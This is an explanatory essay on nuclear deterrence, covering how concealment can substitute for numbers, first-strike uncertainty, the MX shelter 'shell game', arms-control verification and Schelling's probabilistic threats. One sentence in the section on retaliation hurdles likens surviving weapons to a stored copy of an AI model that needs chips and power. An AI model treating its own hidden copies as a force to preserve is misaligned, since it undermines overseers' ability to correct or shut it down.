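# Secrecy and uncertainty about surviving forces as a substitute for numbers in deterrence

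## Retaliation, survival and the usual case for large, visible forces

Deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by persuading would-be attackers that they would lose more than they gained. Between nuclear-armed states, the expected loss comes mostly from retaliation, but the weapons that would retaliate are also targets. Suppose a state owns twenty nuclear missiles and a much stronger rival knows where they all are. The rival may decide that it can destroy them in one strike and suffer no retaliation. The weaker state can build many more missiles so that some must survive, or it can hide the twenty it has so that the rival never knows whether it has found them all, or even whether there are only twenty. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly built more missiles, while China and Israel have relied on some form of concealment.

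To strategists, a *first strike* is an attack meant to destroy the other side's means of retaliation before it can use them. *Counterforce* covers the weapons, sensors and plans for such an attack. The victim's *retaliatory force* is whatever it could still use afterwards. *Survivability* is the chance that a given weapon, or some part of the force, still works after the strike.

A force can look formidable yet have almost no ability to retaliate. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), in a lecture on deterrence, gives the example of the B-17 bombers that the United States stationed in the Philippines in 1941, hoping to make Japan hesitate. The bombers were lined up for take-off, which made them an attractive target, and Japanese aircraft attacked them on the ground.

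Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, made the classic statement of this point for the nuclear age in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958). He argued that deterring an attack means "being able to strike back in spite of it", and that matching the enemy weapon for weapon does not secure this ability. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand warheads. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the bombs would arrive. Even if each bomber were at a separate site, in a shelter strong enough to withstand anything short of a direct hit, its chance of surviving the attack that such an enemy could aim at it would be about one in a million.

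The less likely each weapon is to survive an attack, the more weapons a defender needs. If each of $n$ weapons has the same chance $s$ of surviving, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is $1-(1-s)^n$. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, a defender needs 5 weapons if each has an even chance of surviving, 29 if each has one chance in ten, and 299 if each has one in a hundred. Rovere's ten bombers, each with a one-in-a-million chance, give about one chance in 100,000 that any survives. The formula overstates the defender's chances when the weapons share a weakness. A stolen map of the hiding places or a flaw in the launch system is a *common failure* that exposes or disables all the weapons together, and extra weapons of the same kind then do not help.

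### Four routes to assured retaliation

Large forces are meant to meet a demanding standard called assured retaliation. Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, a study of Chinese nuclear strategy, defines it as a state retaliating with its surviving weapons even in the worst case, a surprise attack that comes without early warning while its forces are at their ordinary level of readiness. Wu lists four ways to meet this standard, all of them difficult for a weaker state.

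The simplest way to preserve the ability to retaliate is to build so many weapons that the survivability of any single one hardly matters. Whether this works depends on the attacker's costs as much as the defender's. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and equipment, cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and that an intercontinental missile costing about sixteen million could destroy an otherwise unprotected squadron. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the exchange favoured the attacker by about ten to one. That ratio reflects the concentration of value at a single bomber base, and Wohlstetter expected dispersed missiles in shelters to do better. But a poor state that tries to outbuild a rich one can expect the rich one to add warheads too.

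A second route is to keep at least one very quiet missile submarine at sea at all times. This requires several boats, because some will always be in port, and quiet propulsion technology that few navies have mastered. Wu, citing American naval intelligence, judged both generations of China's missile submarines too noisy for this role. Even a quiet boat must be able to receive the order to fire. Wohlstetter thought submarines were excellent at surviving but weak at this step, because an enemy could jam long-distance signals or destroy the centres that send them.

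Silos offer a third possibility if their missiles can be launched before the incoming warheads land. This policy, called launch-on-warning, fits poorly with a definition that rules out early warning, and it requires radars or satellites that a weaker state may not have. Its main danger is a false alarm. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019), a history of the idea of nuclear stability, describes an early form of the problem. By October 1957 the US Strategic Air Command was placing up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert. The following April the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, seized on a press report that bombers had taken off in response to meteorites and birds on radar screens. Those bombers could turn back, because the procedure the Air Force adopted had them fly to a set point and continue only if they received a special order. Wohlstetter pointed out that a missile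 in flight could not be dependably recalled.

The last option is to put missiles on vehicles and keep them moving at random. Wu calls this very hard in practice. Weaker states usually keep their mobile missiles in garrisons and send them out in a crisis or for training, so a surprise attack would catch them in garrison. Tunnels help, but an attacker can collapse the entrances and trap the missiles inside. Constant movement also brings accidents and political trouble, and Wohlstetter doubted that European governments would welcome convoys of nuclear missiles on their roads. Keeping forces moving is expensive even for a superpower. In the mid-1950s each American strategic bomber flew an average of 31 hours a month, or about 4 per cent of the time, including flights without bombs, though many people believed that a third of the bombers were in the air at any moment.

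Wu concluded that none of the four routes was open to China, which then had roughly 240 warheads. The first has since become less remote, since China's arsenal could pass 1,000 warheads by 2035, according to Straight Arrow News in *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* The most dangerous of the four is launch-on-warning, and Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that threats to China's ability to retaliate could put it under strong pressure either to adopt that policy or to enlarge its force.

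### The case for numbers in plain view

A rival can check a visible force for itself. Its satellites can count the silos and airfields, and its planners can work out how many would be left after an attack. Wohlstetter held that the only reasonably certain way to keep a reputation for strength was to "display an actual power to our friends as well as our enemies". Such a display helped only if the force could survive. He was arguing against the Thor and Jupiter missiles, which the United States was placing in Europe as a public answer to Soviet rockets and which he expected to be easy targets.

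Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary whom Wu quotes, thought that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, while the Europeans needed 95 per cent to feel safe. Much of the American demand for certainty came from the need to reassure allies, so a state that protects only itself needs less certainty.

Retaliation also had to do enough damage to deter. Wohlstetter noted that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. He estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000, that blast shelters would raise the number needed to about 60, and that shelters deep in rock might raise it above a thousand. One surviving missile is therefore a poor deterrent against an enemy willing to build such shelters and accept losses on the scale of 1941–45. Air & Space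 Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary on Wohlstetter's essay, concluded that deterrent strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal".

Once both superpowers had large forces that could survive an attack, they lost little by telling each other the numbers and had some reason to do so. In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling had described how two adversaries who both want to avoid war can still become tempted to attack, each fearing that the other will strike first. The temptation weakens if both sides protect their retaliatory forces. Secrecy about numbers has the opposite effect, because a side that cannot count its rival's missiles has reason to plan for the worst. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, writes that this line of thought arguably provided the intellectual basis for the first arms control treaties of 1972. Wilson is more sceptical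 about how far the theory drove policy, and argues that Wohlstetter and others attached it to weapons policies they already favoured.

The treaties also required openness for a more practical reason, since a ceiling on missiles means little unless each side can check the other's count. Under the 1972 agreements, this checking was done from space. According to the State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the negotiators looked for ways to verify limits without entering each other's territory, and both governments promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and similar systems or deliberately conceal weapons from them. SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979 but which never came into force, set a ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250. Because each side would count the other's weapons from images,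 a weapon's type had to be clear from its appearance. In the Federation of American Scientists' text of the treaty (1979), the Soviet Union agrees to alter 31 tanker aircraft so that an observer could see they could no longer serve as bombers.

START I, which the two governments signed in 1991, went much further. Each side had to give the other the number, type and location of its launchers and bombers and update the list every six months, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*. Because mobile launchers are hard to count, road-mobile launchers had to be based in areas of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each, according to a companion analysis from the Federation. On request, the owner had twelve hours to open the shelter roofs at selected bases and show the launchers to the other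 side's satellites.

The same rules allowed launchers to leave their bases to train across a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, and to leave that area in an operational dispersal. The ban on concealment did not apply to cover and camouflage at the bases or in the deployment areas. Moscow could therefore tell Washington exactly how many mobile missiles it had without revealing where each would be on the day of an attack. A state whose few missiles sit in fixed silos cannot separate number from location in this way, because an attacker needs only a silo's location to target it. Wu reports that, for this reason, Chinese strategists regard disclosing silo locations as a threat to deterrence.

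The last treaty in this line, New START, provided for up to 18 inspections by each side and about 2,000 notifications a year. According to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*, all of this has been lost since the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps the two largest nuclear arsenals. In *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists expects worst-case planning if the two governments reach no new agreement.

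### What an attacker can be unsure of

Uncertainty deters an attack only if the attacker is the one who is uncertain. Wohlstetter complained that some military commentators had missed this and had taken comfort simply because nuclear war was full of unknowns. If American analysts did not know how accurate Soviet missiles were, that would not restrain the Soviet Union, which did know. The attacker can also remove some of its own doubt by choosing the day and circumstances that suit it best. Its remaining doubts can be about quite different things.

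An attacker may not know whether the victim has nuclear weapons at all. Israel's policy is to neither confirm nor deny that it has them, although few governments now doubt that it does. In the pure case, deterrence by doubt, a state with no nuclear weapons could gain some protection because a rival cannot rule out that it has them.

An attacker that is sure the weapons exist may still not know how many there are or where they are. First-strike uncertainty and China's posture are both mainly about this lack of knowledge. Wu recounts that during the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition flew 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles and afterwards had no evidence that it had destroyed any mobile launchers. Wu warns against reading too much into the case, since American intelligence has put far more peacetime effort into finding China's missiles than it put into finding Iraq's.

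Surviving weapons must also work and reach their targets. This requirement is central to Wohlstetter's theory, in which a retaliatory force has to clear a series of hurdles. After the force survives the attack, someone must decide to retaliate and get the order through, and the weapons must then reach enemy territory, pass the air defences and destroy targets that may be under shelter. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* says the control system, including its people and radios, must also survive the attack it is supposed to deter. A stored copy of an AI model would face a similar hurdle, since it can do nothing without chips and power.

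A country and its potential attacker can judge very differently whether the country's missiles work. In a summary of his study, Wu writes that the United States and the Soviet Union came to believe China could retaliate in the mid-1970s, when it deployed a new intermediate-range missile. China's own leaders became confident of this only in the mid-1980s, once their missile forces could launch independently. Wu's explanation is that outsiders rarely learn whether a missile is operational, so they probably assume that any deployed missile is.

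Finally, the attacker may doubt that the victim would use its surviving weapons. In a paper that President Kennedy read during the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling assumed, according to Gavin, that an early threat of all-out nuclear attack would not be credible enough to protect West Berlin. The United States had working weapons, but the Soviet Union could answer in kind, and an American president might well hold back. Schelling's theory of risky threats starts from this difficulty. McGeorge Bundy's existential deterrence, which is also relevant here, assumes that both sides have survivable forces and relies on the fact that no leader can be sure how a war between them would go.

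Suppose an attacker puts the chance that its victim is armed at 90 per cent, the chance that some weapons would then survive at 30 per cent, the chance that the survivors would work and get through at 80 per cent, and the chance that the victim would use them at 90 per cent. Multiplied together, these give about a 19 per cent chance of retaliation. If the attacker is certain that any one of the four is zero, it expects no retaliation, however high the others are. Even a perfectly hidden missile does not deter an attacker who knows that its crew cannot receive an order. Hiding weapons raises the attacker's estimate of survival but can do little to raise the other three. A state may therefore want to test its missiles in public, so that no rival doubts they fly, while keeping secret how many it has built.

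## How doubt about survivors can deter a first strike

An attacker may not dare to strike first even if it thinks the strike would probably destroy every weapon on the other side. The political scientist Devin Hagerty named this doubt *first-strike uncertainty* in an article on the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan. In a passage that Wu quotes, Hagerty argued that deterring a pre-emptive strike takes only "the planting of a seed of doubt" in the minds of the attacker's leaders about whether they can destroy all the victim's nuclear weapons before it retaliates. Wu restates the idea as the probability that a state which strikes first will suffer nuclear retaliation. Unlike a seed of doubt, which is either present or absent, this probability can be too low to deter anyone.

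### First-strike uncertainty and existential deterrence

Discussions of first-strike uncertainty usually include existential deterrence, an idea of McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. In *The Bishops and the Bomb*, an essay in The New York Review of Books in June 1983, Bundy assumed that each superpower kept enough "survivable strength" that no leader could suppose he might disarm the other completely. Both sides would then find nuclear war overwhelmingly unattractive, whatever the other's doctrine or exact numbers.

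First-strike uncertainty applies where Bundy's premise fails and the attacker has a real chance of destroying the whole opposing force. The attacker holds back because it cannot tell whether it would succeed. Taken literally, Bundy's condition concerns what leaders can suppose, so a small force might meet it if it were hidden well enough. But he was writing about forces with thousands of warheads, many on submarines at sea.

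In a 1985 article about the Cuban missile crisis, the historian Marc Trachtenberg dropped the requirement that the forces be survivable. In his version, "the mere existence of nuclear forces" is enough to deter, because any armed conflict between nuclear states carries some risk of escalation that no policy can remove, and fear of escalation makes governments more careful. This fear may well explain caution over borders and blockades. It is less likely to deter a disarming attack, because an attacker that could destroy the whole opposing force in the first hour would remove most of the risk by attacking.

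### Trading numbers for concealment

Concealment can make up for having far fewer weapons. If each of $n$ weapons has a chance $s$ of surviving a first strike, the chance that at least one survives is $1-(1-s)^n$. Suppose a state has 200 missiles in silos that its rival has mapped, and the rival's warheads are so accurate that each missile has a 1 per cent chance of surviving. The chance that at least one survives is $1-0.99^{200}$, or about 87 per cent. If another state has only 20 missiles but hides them well enough to give each a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one survives is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88 per cent.

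The results are so close because both states can expect two survivors. When $s$ is small, the formula is roughly $1-e^{-ns}$, so the result depends almost entirely on the expected number of survivors, $ns$. Making each weapon ten times more likely to survive then has about the same effect as building ten times as many.

The concealment does not have to be very good. Let $f$ be the chance that the attacker finds a given weapon and $k$ the chance that it destroys a weapon it has found, so that the weapon's survival chance is $s=1-fk$. If $k$ is 99 per cent, a silo whose location the attacker knows has a survival chance of 1 per cent. Survival rises to 10 per cent if the attacker misses about one weapon in eleven. If the attacker can find only half the weapons, three weapons give the same 88 per cent chance that at least one survives as the twenty did. A state can also lower $k$. Wu notes that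 it can put missiles on the far side of a mountain, where the terrain blocks a direct hit.

The two forces still differ in at least two ways. The attacker must use far more warheads against 200 silos than against 20 hiding places. It can also test its own missiles to learn how accurate they are, but it must rely on espionage and sensors to learn about the hiding places, and the defender may not know how far these efforts have progressed.

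The bigger weakness of the formula is that it ignores common failures. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that one occurs and nothing survives. The chance that at least one of the 20 hidden missiles survives becomes

$$0.7\times\left(1-0.9^{20}\right)\approx 0.61.$$

Doubling the force to 40 missiles raises this to 69 per cent, but adding more missiles hidden in the same way can never raise it above 70 per cent. The hidden force is now equivalent to about 95 mapped silos rather than 200. Splitting the original 20 missiles into two groups of ten, hidden by methods that each have an independent 30 per cent chance of failing, also gives about 70 per cent. Splitting larger forces this way raises the maximum to 91 per cent.

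The 61 per cent estimate is right only for an attacker that does not know whether the failure has happened. If the failure is a flaw in the launch system that neither side has noticed, the attacker may go on believing in the full 88 per cent and be deterred by weapons that would not work. If the failure is a stolen map, the rival knows whether it has the map. Seven times in ten it does not, and it faces an 88 per cent chance of retaliation. In the other three cases it faces no such risk, so deterrence has already failed, though the defender may not know it.

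### How much doubt is enough

Whether 61 per cent, or 6 per cent, is enough depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Let $G$ be its gain from a successful first strike, compared with not attacking, let $C$ be the cost of suffering retaliation, and let $p$ be the chance that retaliation comes. An attacker that weighs only expected gains and losses will strike only if

$$G > pC.$$

Deterrence therefore needs $p$ to be at least $G/C$. Healey's rule that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians fits this condition if retaliation would make them lose at least twenty times what they hoped to gain. Healey was speaking of American willingness to retaliate on Europe's behalf, not of how many American missiles would survive, but his figure still applies because the attacker cares about the combined chance that America can and will retaliate. The 95 per cent he thought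 was needed to reassure allies does not enter the inequality, because allies do not decide whether to attack.

If a 5 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker, a hidden force can deter even when it is very unlikely to survive. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 65 per cent chance that the victim is armed, that surviving weapons would work and get through, and that the victim would use them. The chance that at least one weapon survives then needs to be only about 8 per cent. A state with twenty missiles reaches that if each has a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving.

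On these figures almost any doubt would deter, which is close to the position of the political scientist Avery Goldstein. In a 2000 book on the nuclear forces of China, Britain and France, he argued that China's force, though weak, could deter a nuclear attack by creating first-strike uncertainty in the minds of opposing leaders. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006, by contrast, that the United States could disarm China in a first strike and might turn that ability into coercive power. Wu rejects both positions because he thinks that Lieber and Press unreasonably assumed perfect American intelligence, and that Goldstein was too optimistic, since some doubt is too slight to deter. Wu asks "how uncertain is enough?", a variation on the question "how much is enough?" that American planners asked in the Cold War. He answers that the threshold lies somewhere between zero and certainty,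 but does not try to put a number on it.

His evidence comes from China's record. The Soviet Union threatened a nuclear attack in 1969, when China already had a few bombers and missiles, but both superpowers believed China could retaliate once it had hidden mobile missiles in the mid-1970s. In a later study, *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled nuclear attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found China's ability to retaliate far from assured in all three cases and inferred that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low.

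China's leaders may have been right to think so little was enough, but the absence of an attack does not prove it. A rival with little to gain from attacking would have stayed at peace whether $p$ was 5 per cent or 50. The 1969 crisis is more informative, because Soviet leaders seriously considered using nuclear weapons. Even then, they had other reasons to hold back, including the prospect of an endless guerrilla war.

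The threshold also moves during a crisis. In the inequality, not attacking costs the attacker nothing. Suppose instead that its leaders see a chance $q$ that the other side will strike first, and that this would cost them as much as retaliation. They now prefer to strike if

$$p < \frac{G}{C}+q.$$

A 20 per cent chance of retaliation may deter the attacker in an ordinary year but not in a week when it puts $q$ at 40 per cent. A small hidden force can itself raise $q$, since its owner may be tempted to fire before the attacker finds it. So a force that deters in peacetime with only a small chance of retaliation may be least reliable in a crisis, when a government most needs it.

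### When certainty deters better

Doubt about surviving forces can deter an attack, but it does not necessarily deter better than certainty. One state might be certain to have two missiles left after an attack, while another has an even chance of having none or four. Both would have two on average, but the second could retaliate only half the time.

A state with an uncertain number of surviving missiles usually deters less than one certain to have the same average number, because a retaliating state aims first at what its enemy values most, so each additional missile does less damage. Suppose the first surviving missile would do 100 units of damage, the second 60, the third 40 and the fourth 20. A state certain to have two survivors would do 160 units of damage. A state with an even chance of four survivors or none would do 220 or nothing, an average of 110. An attacker that expects to gain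 130 would strike the second state and leave the first alone.

Doubt that applies to the whole force at once has the same effect on the survival formula. With 20 missiles and a known survival chance of 10 per cent each, the chance of at least one survivor is 88 per cent. If the attacker instead thinks the survival chance is equally likely to be zero for every missile or 20 per cent for every missile, the average is still 10 per cent, but the chance of at least one survivor falls to 49 per cent.

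In some cases, however, a chance of four surviving missiles deters better than the certainty of two. If the attacker's missile defence can stop only two missiles, two survivors would do no damage, while four would get two through. The same is true of the kind of enemy Wohlstetter worried about, with shelters and a high tolerance for losses, if it could accept being hit by two warheads but not four.

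Hiding usually helps a weak state by raising its rival's average estimate of what would survive a first strike, and it also makes the rival less certain. Suppose a weak state has 20 missiles, each with a 1 per cent chance of surviving if the rival knows where they are. The chance that at least one survives is then 18 per cent. A strong state also has 20 missiles, but protects them well enough that each has a 20 per cent chance even if the rival knows all about them. Its chance of at least one survivor is 99 per cent. If both states keep quiet, and the rival thinks a silent state is equally likely to be weak or strong, it puts the chance of a survivor at a little under 60 per cent for each. If the rival would attack only when that chance is below 40 per cent, silence protects the weak state and the strong state remains safe. If the rival would attack at anything below 70 per cent, silence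 protects neither, although the strong state could have deterred the attack by showing its force.

Doubt about survivors helps a state whose force would not survive if the attacker knew the facts, but it can harm a state whose force would survive even then. Wu draws a similar contrast between the United States, which has treated uncertainty as a threat and built larger forces to guard against it, and China, which has treated it as an advantage that lets it manage with fewer weapons.

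### Attackers who dislike risk

Real leaders may not go by averages. A risk-averse attacker gives extra weight to very bad outcomes, so a lower chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. Risk aversion can also narrow the gap in deterrent effect between certain and uncertain survivors. In the example above, suppose the attacker weighs losses by their square, so that a loss twice as large counts four times as much. Two certain survivors then deter it only slightly better than an even chance of none or four. If it weighs losses by their cube, the even chance deters it more than the two certain survivors do. But a government that thinks it is losing a war, or its hold on power, may accept a gamble that it would refuse in better times.

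*Ambiguity aversion* is a dislike of unknown odds. Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND analyst, described the standard example in 1961. Many people would rather bet on a draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they are asked to bet on. An attacker planning a first strike usually faces unknown odds, as with the second urn. Its intelligence service may be able to say only that the chance of a survivor is between 18 and 99 per cent. A strongly ambiguity-averse leader would act as if the chance were close to 99 per cent, so this uncertainty would deter that leader far more than a known risk of 60 per cent.

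But the same dislike of ambiguity could push the attacker to strike early if it cannot tell how fast a hidden force is growing or whether its owner is about to use it, because the odds of waiting are then unknown too. Secrecy about location creates less of this danger than secrecy about numbers or intentions, because an attacker that knows its rival has exactly twenty missiles can put an upper limit on the damage it risks by waiting.

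Worst-case estimates also tend to favour the side that hides its forces. Wu argues that they lead each side to overestimate the other's ability to retaliate while seeing its own clearly, which makes both more cautious. If the owner of the hidden force also plans for the worst, it would presumably use the low end of the range. The attacker could then put the chance of retaliation by the same twenty missiles at 99 per cent, while the owner puts it at 18 per cent.

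A state would be unwise to count on an enemy's doubt about its surviving forces to deter a first strike. Intelligence officers who would be blamed for missing something have reason to plan for the worst, but their doubt deters only if it reaches the leader who decides whether to strike. Officials who want a war, or who have just bought an expensive system for finding missiles, have reason to be optimistic.

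### The MX shelter plan

The United States once designed a missile force around an attacker's uncertainty. *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing* (Soule and Davison, 1979), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, reported that by the early to middle 1980s the Soviet Union would probably be able to destroy more than 90 per cent of the 1,054 American missiles in silos. In September 1979 President Carter chose to hide 200 new MX missiles, with ten warheads each, among 4,600 concrete shelters in the Great Basin of Nevada and Utah, with a separate cluster of 23 shelters for each missile. *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability* (Medalia, 1981), a report for the Congressional Research Service, called such a system "a giant shell game".

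The number of missiles was to be public and only their locations secret. About every six months, a transporter would stop at all 23 shelters in a cluster, and at each one the crew would swap a missile for a dummy, a dummy for a missile, or one dummy for another. The dummies were 500,000-pound arches of steel and concrete that imitated the mass of a missile and its launcher. In the version that Soule and Davison studied, which had vertical shelters, the dummies would also give off heat and noise like a missile's, and empty shelters would draw as much electricity as full ones and send signals at random times. Repair crews would also visit shelters that had nothing to repair.

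The Air Force also had to persuade Moscow that no cluster held a second missile. Shelters would have viewing doors that crews could open so that Soviet satellites could see inside, and a mound of earth that took at least a day to move would block the entrance to each cluster. GAO, Congress's audit office, thought some of these features, especially the viewing doors, were unnecessary.

Medalia used an Air Force planning figure of about 2,700 accurate Soviet warheads available for an attack on the MX force, each with an 85 per cent chance of destroying its target shelter. Without knowing where the missiles were, Soviet planners could do no better than aim one warhead at each of 2,700 shelters. The attack would destroy about 2,295 shelters, half the total, along with half the missiles. About 100 missiles carrying 1,000 warheads would survive. If the number of warheads, $W$, does not exceed the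 number of shelters, $H$, the share of missiles that survives is $1-0.85W/H$.

If the Soviet Union built more warheads, the United States would need more shelters, more missiles or both. Medalia cites an official projection that, without treaty limits, the Soviet Union could aim 7,000 warheads at the system by 1990 and 12,000 by 1995. The table uses the same 85 per cent for several cases, all of which assume that the locations stay secret.

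| MX missiles | Shelters | Soviet warheads used | Missiles expected to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4,600 | 2,700 | about 100 |
| 200 | 4,600 | 7,000 | about 17 |
| 360 | 8,250 | 7,000 | about 100 |
| 550 | 12,500 | 12,000 | about 100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 | about 2 |

The bottom row shows a cheaper version that the Reagan administration considered in 1981. If the Soviet Union aimed two warheads at every shelter, the 900 empty shelters would not improve the missiles' chances of survival, because it could have aimed two warheads at each missile even if there were no empty shelters. Medalia put the cost at $14.5 billion per surviving missile. Soule and Davison had found the same effect in their larger design of 310 missiles and 5,500 shelters, where the first 2,500 shelters would have preserved only about 150 of the 1,000 warheads wanted. They called the system "indivisible" because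 Congress could not get half the benefit by building half of it.

Soule and Davison expected about 100 missiles to survive in their full design, with a 10 per cent chance that fewer than 80 would. If each missile's fate were independent of the others, that chance would be below 1 per cent, so they may have allowed for errors that would affect the whole attack.

All these figures depended on keeping secret which shelters held missiles. A missile gives off many detectable signs, such as heat, sound, and magnetic and chemical traces. Medalia pointed out that a single detectable difference between full and empty shelters would cut the number of targets from 4,600 to 200. Soviet planners could then have aimed four warheads at each missile, 800 in all, leaving about one chance in ten that even one MX survived. Soule and Davison warned that if the Soviet Union found a way to tell full shelters from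 empty ones, the United States might have little or no warning of this before a war.

Supporters of the plan answered, in effect, that first-strike uncertainty would deter the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders could not be sure that they had broken the secret either, and they would be staking their country's survival on it. The Air Force would also keep a team of experts trying to find the missiles, as the Navy did for its submarines, and fix any leak they found. The argument is reasonable against a sensor that works most of the time, but weaker against several independent sensors that agree, because their agreement would remove much of the Soviet Union's doubt without the United States learning anything more. Guy Barasch of Los Alamos National Laboratory thought that the United States could keep the secret through the 1980s but worried about the situation 20 or 25 years on.

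Critics also complained that the plan left the United States in doubt rather than the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union could count the shelters and knew how many warheads it had. The United States could only estimate the number of Soviet warheads, and the treaties of the time did not prevent Moscow from stockpiling spare missiles. Soule and Davison calculated that 5,500 extra shelters, built to guard against 4,500 undeclared warheads, would add as much as $14 billion to a system that already cost about $35 billion. GAO told Congress that nobody could predict how many missiles and shelters the country would finally need, or what they would cost.

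By September 1981 the estimated cost of developing and building the 4,600-shelter system was $40.7 billion. Ranchers, Native Americans and environmentalists objected to it, and in May the Mormon Church, to which more than 70 per cent of Utah's people belonged, asked the government to find an alternative. The church cited the shortage of water, the influx of tens of thousands of temporary workers and the destruction an attack on the shelters would cause. Reagan had opposed the plan in his election campaign. His reasons, in Medalia's judgement, were apparently its social and environmental effects, cost and complexity. According to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*, Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, set up a panel in March 1981 to review the options.

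The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), written for Congress, identified five feasible ways to base the missile and found serious risks, high costs or other major drawbacks in each. The Christian Science Monitor's *More-secure MX systems studied* reported that the shelter plan was one of the five. Reagan dropped that plan on 2 October 1981. The Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles into existing Minuteman silos, whose locations the Soviet Union had known for years.

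## Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's theory grew out of the problem of defending West Berlin. NATO's conventional forces could not hold the city, and an American threat of all-out nuclear war to protect it was not credible. Joshua Pollack, in Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), thinks it only a modest exaggeration to say that the classic American writing on deterrence was entirely about defending the city. He adds that a threat to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons is much easier to believe, because revenge is a strong motive.

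In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) proposes threatening to raise the risk of a nuclear war instead of threatening to start one. In chapter 7 he works out when a probable punishment is a better threat than a certain one. In chapter 8 he explains how a government could make such a threat when it would never choose to carry out the punishment.

### Cutting a threat down to size

A promise has to be kept if it succeeds, while a threat has to be carried out only if it fails. Someone who promises more than necessary therefore has to provide the excess, but someone who threatens more than necessary loses nothing if the other side gives in. A person with a grenade who would prefer tear gas could make the threat smaller by threatening only a small chance of setting the grenade off. There would be little point in reducing the threat if it were sure to work.

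One argument for a smaller threat is that threats can fail. The threatener may have misjudged what the other side wants, the message may not get through, or the other side may already have committed itself to a course it cannot reverse.

Suppose a state could seize a piece of territory worth 40 to it, and a nuclear war would cost it 1,000. If seizing the territory brings a 5 per cent risk of war, the expected loss is $0.05\times1{,}000=50$. To a state that is neutral about risk, this weighs the same as a certain loss of 50. The state would also keep the territory only 95 per cent of the time, so that the prize is worth 38 to it, and on balance it expects to lose 12 by attacking. In general, if $g$ is the prize and $L$ the loss, a threatened chance of war $\pi$ deters when

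$$\pi > \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

Here the minimum is 40/1,040, or just under 4 per cent.

Now suppose the defender has the same stakes, but its threat has a 10 per cent chance of failing, however large the threat is. Losing the territory without a war counts as zero. If the defender commits itself to certain war, its expected payoff is $0.9\times40-0.1\times1{,}000=-64$, which is worse than making no threat. If it commits itself to a 5 per cent chance of war, its expected payoff is $36-5=31$. Any chance between about 4 and 36 per cent is worth threatening, and the best choice is just above the minimum.

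Schelling acknowledged that this rests on the special assumption that raising a threat above the minimum makes it no more likely to work. Real opponents vary, as burglars do, and a higher chance of punishment usually deters more of them. A defender unsure how much its opponent wants the territory should therefore threaten somewhat more than the minimum.

A threat can also be carried out by accident, even when the other side is willing to comply. In Schelling's example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe this until the car speeds up, and once it does, they may crash before the hitchhiker can obey. The driver can make the threat only by starting to carry it out. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and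 certain to crash at sixty, the driver would have no way to threaten the hitchhiker.

Such accidents also limit how much risk the defender should threaten. Suppose the stakes are the same as before, there are no other kinds of failure, and the risk of accidental war is half the risk the defender threatens. The threat is then worth making only if the threatened risk is below about 8 per cent. If the two risks are equal, no threat is worth making, because any threat large enough to deter gives the defender an expected loss greater than the value of the territory.

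### Threats that nobody fully controls

A leader who promises to decide on nuclear war by drawing lots must still choose to obey the result. Opponents will expect the leader to refuse, so the threat needs a source of chance that the leader cannot overrule. Schelling usually advised threatening that one *will* act, because saying that one *may* act admits that one has kept the choice. He made an exception for threats of the form "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure."

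The uncertainty might come from a false alarm, a mechanical failure, an ally's actions, panic, or a government's confused decision-making. For instance, Soviet pressure on Berlin might lead the United States to put its bombers on alert, and a false alarm is more dangerous when forces are ready to attack. Soviet leaders could fear an accidental war even if they were sure no American president would deliberately go to war over Berlin.

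Schelling compared the two sides to climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because jumping would kill both. But he pictured the brink as a curved slope that steepens towards the chasm, where nobody can tell exactly how firm the footing is. A climber who steps further down makes it more likely that both will fall, and the other may give in to end the danger. Schelling used *brinkmanship* to mean this deliberate creation of a shared risk.

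To raise the risk of war, a government has to do something that makes the situation harder to control, such as sending an armoured column towards Berlin or bringing a new kind of weapon into a limited war. It cannot simply announce that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. Schelling thought of the American troops in Europe as a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance device, so that the daily odds of general war would rise as an invader crossed one after another. People usually described the troops as a single trip wire that would either set off a general war or fail to.

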